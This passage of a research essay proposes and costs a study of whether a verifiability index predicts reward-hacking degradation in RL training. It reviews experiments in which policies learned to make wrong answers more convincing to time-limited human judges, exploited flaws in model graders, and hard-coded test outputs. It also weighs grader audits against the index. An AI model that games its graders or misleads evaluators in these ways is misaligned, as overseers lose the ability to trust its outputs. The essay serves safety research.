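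*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that experiments broadly fit this account. In one, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, which the formula does not predict. In another study, random errors lowered scores by up to 30.7 points when training had a fixed length and a penalty on KL distance. The OLMo run with random rejections also scored 13.5 points lower than the run with perfect checking, so random errors are not always harmless.

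Zhang's errors were systematic too, since a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. They probably did little harm because no single habit would exploit them across many problems. Even within the largest recurring error, all 55 definitely wrong programs were different. This resembles the multiplication experiment, in which wrong answers accepted on few prompts tended to become rarer. A forecast of degradation may therefore need to account for how common an exploitable habit is before training, as well as the number of prompts on which it is rewarded.

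### Judges with limited time

Programs and keyword rules are convenient to manipulate, but the index is mostly about human judgement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

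Judges accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers after training. For story questions, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models had barely become more accurate, so approval rose mainly because wrong answers had become more convincing.

Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so this result doesn't show that limited checking time causes degradation, although researchers sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The training reward also came from reward models or, for programs, the two easiest tests, rather than from the judges' verdicts. In a more relevant comparison, reported in an appendix, they trained on true correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

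In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to replicate the story results and failed. They found that the original code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model was not given the story at all. When they reran the original set-up, the policy output the same letter about 98% of the time. After they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

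Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result to the missing text, but their follow-up only partly supports this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text therefore prevented learning, but the decline also depended on something else, perhaps the older model. They reran only one of the two story set-ups, and did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

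*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which training on human feedback made evaluators more satisfied and misleading language more frequent. The study did not repeat the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

The failed replication also shows how easily a change in verifiability can change the task. Restoring the stories made the answers easier to check, because the reward model could compare them with the text. It also gave the policy the information it needed to answer the questions. To isolate verifiability, a researcher would give the policy the full story in every run and change only what the reward model receives.

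### One manipulation for each component

A study could manipulate agreement, checking time and evidence about outcomes separately:

| Component | Harder to check | Easier to check | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | one judge per comparison | majority of nine judges | number of judgements, spread of proxy rewards |
| Checking cost | one minute per comparison | thirty minutes | price, fatigue, agreement |
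| Resolution delay | early evidence | final outcome | what the reward measures, how noisy it is |

In each case, the researcher trains two reward models on the same comparisons, labelled differently for each, then trains a policy against each model. The gold reward has to come from a third source. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, answers and checker's verdicts in the training record look the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so the record can't replace the gold reward.

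**Agreement.** Nine judges for each of 10,000 comparisons make 90,000 judgements, so any benefit might come from the extra judgements rather than from combining verdicts. A third reward model, trained on 90,000 comparisons with one judge each, would help distinguish these explanations. More consistent labels may also widen the spread of proxy rewards, so the researcher should compare the runs at equal KL distance as well as equal steps.

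A larger panel could even make degradation worse. Suppose a confident tone fools 60% of judges. One randomly chosen judge will reward it 60% of the time, but a majority of a nine-judge panel will reward it 73% of the time. The panel removes independent mistakes but makes shared ones more consistent. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the "python" error led to collapse when the checker made it every time, but was almost harmless when the checker made it half the time. Perfect consistency would not prevent degradation either, since gold reward also fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where one model supplied all the labels.

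The manipulation also changes only how much of the judges' disagreement reaches the reward model, not how much they disagree. Clearer instructions could make the judges agree more, but might also change what counts as a good answer.

**Checking time.** The researcher randomly assigns comparisons to a limit of one or thirty minutes, with the same pool of judges and the same access to reference material. Judges with only one minute couldn't finish reading long answers, so they would have to guess from the opening or the layout. Slow checking might cause degradation through such guessing, so the measured effect should include it. The measured effect should not include fatigue, which short sessions would limit. Judges with more time may also agree more often, so the experiment could change agreement as well as checking time. Measuring agreement under both limits would reveal this.

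**Resolution delay.** Forecasting questions that resolved after the policy's training data ends are the best material. One reward could score each forecast against the crowd's average a week after the question opened, and the other could score it against the outcome. Both rewards are available immediately, so the experiment tests early evidence as a substitute for the outcome, rather than the effect of waiting.

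Later evidence isn't always a better reward. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, 70% is a good forecast, but a reward based on the outcome will score it poorly the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen. The crowd's average may be close to 70%, in which case a reward based on it would score the forecast well. This design is also hard to extend to other tasks. An election result can be used to score any forecast because it doesn't depend on what the policy predicted. But when the policy writes a new diet for a patient, nobody knows what would have happened if the patient had followed it. For such tasks, the researcher could train the reward models on old answers with known early and late outcomes, but those models may score the policy's new answers inaccurately.

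### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher tries the agreement manipulation on legal advice, where judges often disagree, and unit conversion, where they rarely do. The numbers below are invented and show the drop in gold reward from peak to end, in standard deviations of true quality.

| Category | One judge | Nine judges | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
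| Unit conversion | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Better labels reduced the drop by 0.15 in the category with more disagreement and by 0.03 in the other, a difference-in-differences of 0.12. We'd expect a larger reduction in the first category if disagreement contributes to degradation.

The estimate combines four averages, so it is less precise than any of them. If the averages have independent errors and each has a standard error of 0.04, the estimate has a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.28. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error and narrow the interval to about 0.04 to 0.20.

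The result also depends on whether reductions are measured in absolute or proportional terms. If using nine judges had cut both drops by 37.5%, the improvements would have been 0.15 and 0.045, and the difference-in-differences would still have been about 0.11, only because the original drop was larger for legal advice. The researcher should decide beforehand which kind of reduction the hypothesis is about.

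Even a precise estimate would leave much of the difference between the categories unexplained. Legal advice fell by 0.28 more than unit conversion with one judge, and by 0.16 more with nine. The remaining 0.16 could come from difficulty, poor coverage in the reward model's training data, or mistakes that all nine judges share. The 0.12 reduction may not be due to disagreement either. The researcher assigned the labels but not the categories, so legal advice might have responded more because its answers are longer. Repeating the manipulation in many categories would show whether the improvement follows agreement after controlling for length and difficulty.

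Verifiability can also affect degradation within tasks without correlating with it across tasks, for instance if developers already use their largest panels where judges disagree most. Conversely, finding no effect within tasks wouldn't rule out a large one across them. No number of judges will make a poem as easy to check as a sum, and going from one judge to nine may make little difference to how poems are graded.

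## Why has no public study yet done this cleanly?

A clean study needs human judgements and training runs for the same 30 or more kinds of task, but groups that publish rarely collect both. As of December 2026, no known study correlates agreement, checking cost or resolution delay with the decline in gold reward across categories. One could exist outside the preprint literature, for example on a forum, on a company blog or in a company's private files.

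### The closest studies

Seven experiments each meet some of the requirements, and two of them bear directly on how to spend money on such a study. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) audited language-model judges of mathematical answers to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement between two judges to filter answers during training.

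| Study | Measured before training | Index components | Categories | Gold reward | Runs per setting | Confounders | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | verifier's accuracy per domain | none | 2 | panel of three models | 1 | controlled within domains only | avoided by separate policies |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | leakiness of each problem | none | 1 | extra tests | 5 | same problems, adjusted for difficulty | not handled |
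| Lyu and colleagues | exposure of each flaw | none | 1 | answer key | 3 | starting frequency of flaws varied by design | not handled |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | each verifier's distance from the truth | none | 1 | exact verifier | some replications | same task | only one task |
| Liu and colleagues | nothing | agreement, during training | 2 | model judge or answer key | 5 in science | same rubrics | not handled |
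| Kim and colleagues | reward models' benchmark scores | none | 1 | answer key | mostly no training | same problems | mostly no training |
| Li, Pandey and Chen | share of prompts with the same wrong answer | none | 1 | exact answers | 10 | same problems | measured |

None of the seven studies measured how long people need to check an answer or how long an outcome takes to arrive, and none covered more than two domains. The indices by Spangher and colleagues and by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cover many more tasks but include no training runs.

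Studies cover a narrow range of tasks largely because researchers want a gold reward they can trust. Mathematics and code have exact ones, so most careful experiments use them. But these tasks all sit near the top of any verifiability index, so there is almost no variation in the index to correlate with degradation.

### Data that different groups hold

Preference datasets contain the verdicts of individual judges, but many have too few categories or too few judges. Wang and colleagues released data from more than 6,400 annotators, but the data have only four broad subsets and lack the discarded verdicts. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 came with only combined verdicts until Zhang and colleagues published the individual ones with the creators' support.

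A large dataset can also be useless for measuring agreement. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page, the dataset has 128,287 comparisons, each judged only by the person who wrote the prompt. The same prompt almost never appears twice, so there are no second opinions to compare.

Training studies, by contrast, lack data from human checkers. Deng and colleagues recorded more than 19.3 million answers to programming problems during their runs, and a program labelled each one as correct, cheating or other. Their data therefore include no human disagreement or checking times.

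Liu and colleagues came closer to joining the two kinds of data, because two language-model judges rated every answer during training. In medicine, averaging the ratings gave a final HealthBench score of 0.307. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised it to 0.347, which suggests that disagreement is a sign of unreliable rewards. But they measured disagreement on answers the policy wrote during training, and used it to improve the policy rather than to forecast which kinds of task would decline.

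Resolution delay is the hardest component to add afterwards, because someone has to decide for each prompt which later event would settle it. Even a study that carefully logs checking costs can omit this delay. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) sets out a training experiment that reports the number of verifier calls, the tokens they use and their latency at every checkpoint. That latency is computing time, which is part of checking cost, not the wait for an outcome.

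Companies that buy preference data and train on it must have both the labels and the training records, but there is good evidence that they rarely publish the two together. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the default terms of data contracts often prohibit release, and that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. His slides for *Lecture 8* describe the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited. There is no public evidence that any company has computed an index for each category and compared it with later degradation. Companies may not have kept the checking times either.

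### Obstacles that money would not remove

More money or openness could fix all the obstacles described so far, but only part of the shortage of trusted gold rewards for contested tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of 18 automatic judges on the harder half of disputed rubric criteria, where balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85% (guessing would score 50%). Experts with enough time could probably do better, but hiring them would be expensive.

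Experts will still disagree where the dispute is about taste or values. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* argues that if some disagreement is irreducible, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate. Such a verifier can't match every person's verdict, but a study can define the gold reward as the average verdict of a stated group and estimate it more precisely by collecting more judgements. More judgements won't settle which group to ask, though. If poets thought a model's poems had got worse and casual readers thought they had got better, whether the poetry had degraded would depend on which group the experimenter chose.

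Another fundamental limit is that an index computed before training describes only the answers the model gave before training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, found that every agreement rate it collected came from attempts that nobody had optimized to fool the verifier. It recommends labelling attempts from the first and last checkpoints in the same way, to show how much the verifier's errors have grown. But researchers can make that comparison only after training, too late to use it in a forecast.

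### A feasible study

A team could run a useful first version with 30 categories and a policy of about 4 billion parameters. It would publish its index formula, main outcome and thresholds, then take these steps:

1. Choose the categories from as many subjects as possible, with prompts of similar length and difficulty. Include some hard tasks that are easy to check and some easy ones on which people disagree.
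2. Measure the index on 40 prompts per category. Five judges compare three pairs of answers to each prompt, without writing justifications, and the software logs how long they take.
3. Train a reward model for each category on 1,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers. A different pool of judges gives one verdict on each.
4. Train five policies per category from the same starting model, with different random seeds, for 500 steps each. Save ten checkpoints.
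5. Score answers to 300 test prompts at every checkpoint with an automatic judge, and use these scores to locate the peak. Experts then score the starting, peak and final answers to 100 other prompts per category, spread over the five runs.
6. Vary the checker in six categories, three with high agreement and three with low. Relabel the same comparisons by a majority of five judges, train new reward models on those labels, and train five more policies per category.
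7. Test resolution delay on forecasting questions. Reward five policies according to the outcomes and five according to the crowd's early average, then see whether the difference in gold reward grows with the delay.
8. Train five policies on all 30 categories together, to see whether the categories decline in the same order as they did separately.

Delay has a separate experiment because most of the 30 categories will have no event that settles whether an answer was good. The training runs are fairly long because some exploits take a while to appear. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases that researchers had planted in a judge, and they never exploited the other two.

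If the index and the measured declines both have a reliability of 0.75, 30 categories give 80% power only when the true correlation is at least about 0.66. Training 75 categories twice each would take the same number of main runs and could detect weaker correlations, but most of the labelling cost rises with the number of categories, and two runs per category give a poor estimate of the variation between runs. Thirty categories are a sensible start, and a larger study could follow if the result is promising.

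### What it would cost

The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues, which used two sizes of model, took about 9,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. At their average for each size, the 150 main runs here would take about 2,000 hours with a 0.6-billion-parameter policy or 7,400 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Their larger policies trained for only 193 steps on average, so training the larger policy for 500 steps, and adding the 45 runs for the checker, delay and mixture experiments, would bring the total to about 25,000 hours. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a reward model takes more computation than the test suites that Deng and colleagues used, and mixed runs need extra steps to give each category as much training.

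The most useful published figure for human labelling comes from *Modeling human preference*, a blog post by the data-labelling company Toloka. Toloka's annotators took 10 to 15 minutes per comparison, including a short written justification. They skipped tasks that needed university-level knowledge or more than half an hour. The budget below assumes 12.5 minutes per comparison at $14 an hour, the rate participants earned in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. It also assumes that experts spend half an hour per answer at $100 an hour, that a processor-hour costs $2, and that an automatic verdict costs one cent.

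| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements for the index | 18,000 (3,750 hours) | $52,500 |
| Labels for the reward models | 30,000 (6,250 hours) | $87,500 |
| Extra labels for the checker experiment | 24,000 (5,000 hours) | $70,000 |
| Expert gold scores | 9,000 answers (4,500 hours) | $450,000 |
| Automatic gold scores | about 1 million | $10,000 |
| Training | 195 runs (25,000 processor-hours) | $50,000 |
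| Total | | $720,000 |

Training accounts for only 7% of the total and expert scoring for more than 60%, so cheaper computing would hardly reduce it. The ordinary judgements could also cost much more than shown. If a third of them needed specialists at $100 an hour, the first three rows would rise from $210,000 to $640,000. These figures cover only wages, not a labelling company's margin or project management. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, so the study would be expensive for a university group but ordinary for a large developer.

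Public datasets could replace only some of the new labels. As Lambert explains, preference data work best when the compared answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, but the answers in existing datasets come from other models. Time is less of a problem. If each annotator did 30 tasks a day, the limit Toloka set, 100 annotators would finish all 72,000 judgements in 24 working days.

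### How to read the results

The results would support the index if categories with lower scores declined more, with a correlation stronger than 0.36, the threshold for significance with 30 categories. The correlation should appear with both the experts' scores and the automatic ones. The index should also predict declines in categories left out of the fit better than the simpler forecasts do. Only the checker experiment could show that verifiability causes the decline. If it does, majority labels should help the low-agreement categories most. With only six categories, the experiment could detect only a large difference.

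A zero correlation, or one in the wrong direction, would count against the index, provided that the categories clearly differed in how much they declined. After correction for reliabilities of 0.75, the 95% interval around a measured correlation of zero would be about ±0.48, just narrow enough to exclude a true correlation of 0.5. Predicting decline no better than the subject label would also count against the index, even if the correlation was strong.

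Many plausible results would be inconclusive. A correlation of 0.2 in the predicted direction has an interval from −0.17 to 0.52 even before any correction, so the index could be useful or useless. The study would also be uninformative if hardly any category declined, as happened with the weak tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, or if the five runs ranked the categories very differently. A pilot with five or six categories could reveal either problem before the team paid for most of the expert scores. The results would also be hard to interpret if the experts and the automatic judge disagreed most about the low-index categories.

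### The case for auditing the grader instead

A developer could spend the money looking for errors in its own graders. Lyu and colleagues show how informative this can be. For each of 14 known kinds of worthless answer that language-model judges sometimes accept, they measured how often the policy wrote it before reinforcement learning and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of answers per training step gives the *exposure*, the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers of that kind per step.

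Policies learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first flaw they exploited always had the highest exposure. Using the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right flaw in only 6 of the 12 runs, and using the policy's habits alone did so in 2. The judge's general accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance. This suggests that verifiability indices may also predict poorly, since they too leave out what the policy tends to write. The audits took about 12 of the project's 242 processor-hours.

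An audit also identifies particular errors that researchers can fix, whereas a low verifiability score does not. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an earlier audit of two coding benchmarks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks checked had tests that accepted a wrong solution. Anyone who finds such a task can write better tests for it. Moya and colleagues use correctness labels from audited answers to adjust the training updates, which reduced exploitation and increased correctness in simple simulated decision problems.

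The evidence for audits has limits too. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on examples, because only 19 of the policy's 174,760 original answers contained any of them. No exploitation appeared in the three control runs without planting. All the runs used one small policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and exploitation occurred only on the harder problems. In several runs, a different flaw later replaced the one that exposure had ranked first.

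Exposure might also fail when one kind of error consists of many unrelated mistakes. In one environment that Deng and colleagues studied, a policy could earn full reward by passing only the example tests in the prompt. Before training, most of the faulty programs that passed were ordinary incorrect attempts and few hard-coded the expected outputs, but hard-coding came to dominate. Because the tests accepted both, ranking these two broad types by exposure would have wrongly put ordinary incorrect attempts first.

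The best argument for the index is that audits are hardest where the index would be most useful. An auditor needs a trusted way to recognize wrongly accepted answers. An answer key provides one, but without a key the checking is slow or disputed. Auditing a grader against its own rubric also misses whatever the rubric leaves out, which was the main problem in Scale AI's medical run with the strong verifier. And an audit requires a finished grader, whereas a developer could compute the index while deciding which graders to build.

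The audit is the better purchase for a developer that already has a grader and an answer key. In other cases, the choice depends on relative costs. At the prices above, the index costs $1,750 per category, and an expert audit of 100 accepted answers costs $5,000. Auditing all 30 categories would cost $150,000. Computing the index for all 30 and auditing only the ten with the lowest scores would cost $102,500, but the saving is worthwhile only if those ten include the worst graders. If 20 categories have no answer key, auditing only those would cost $100,000 and require no index, so the study should also test that simple rule.
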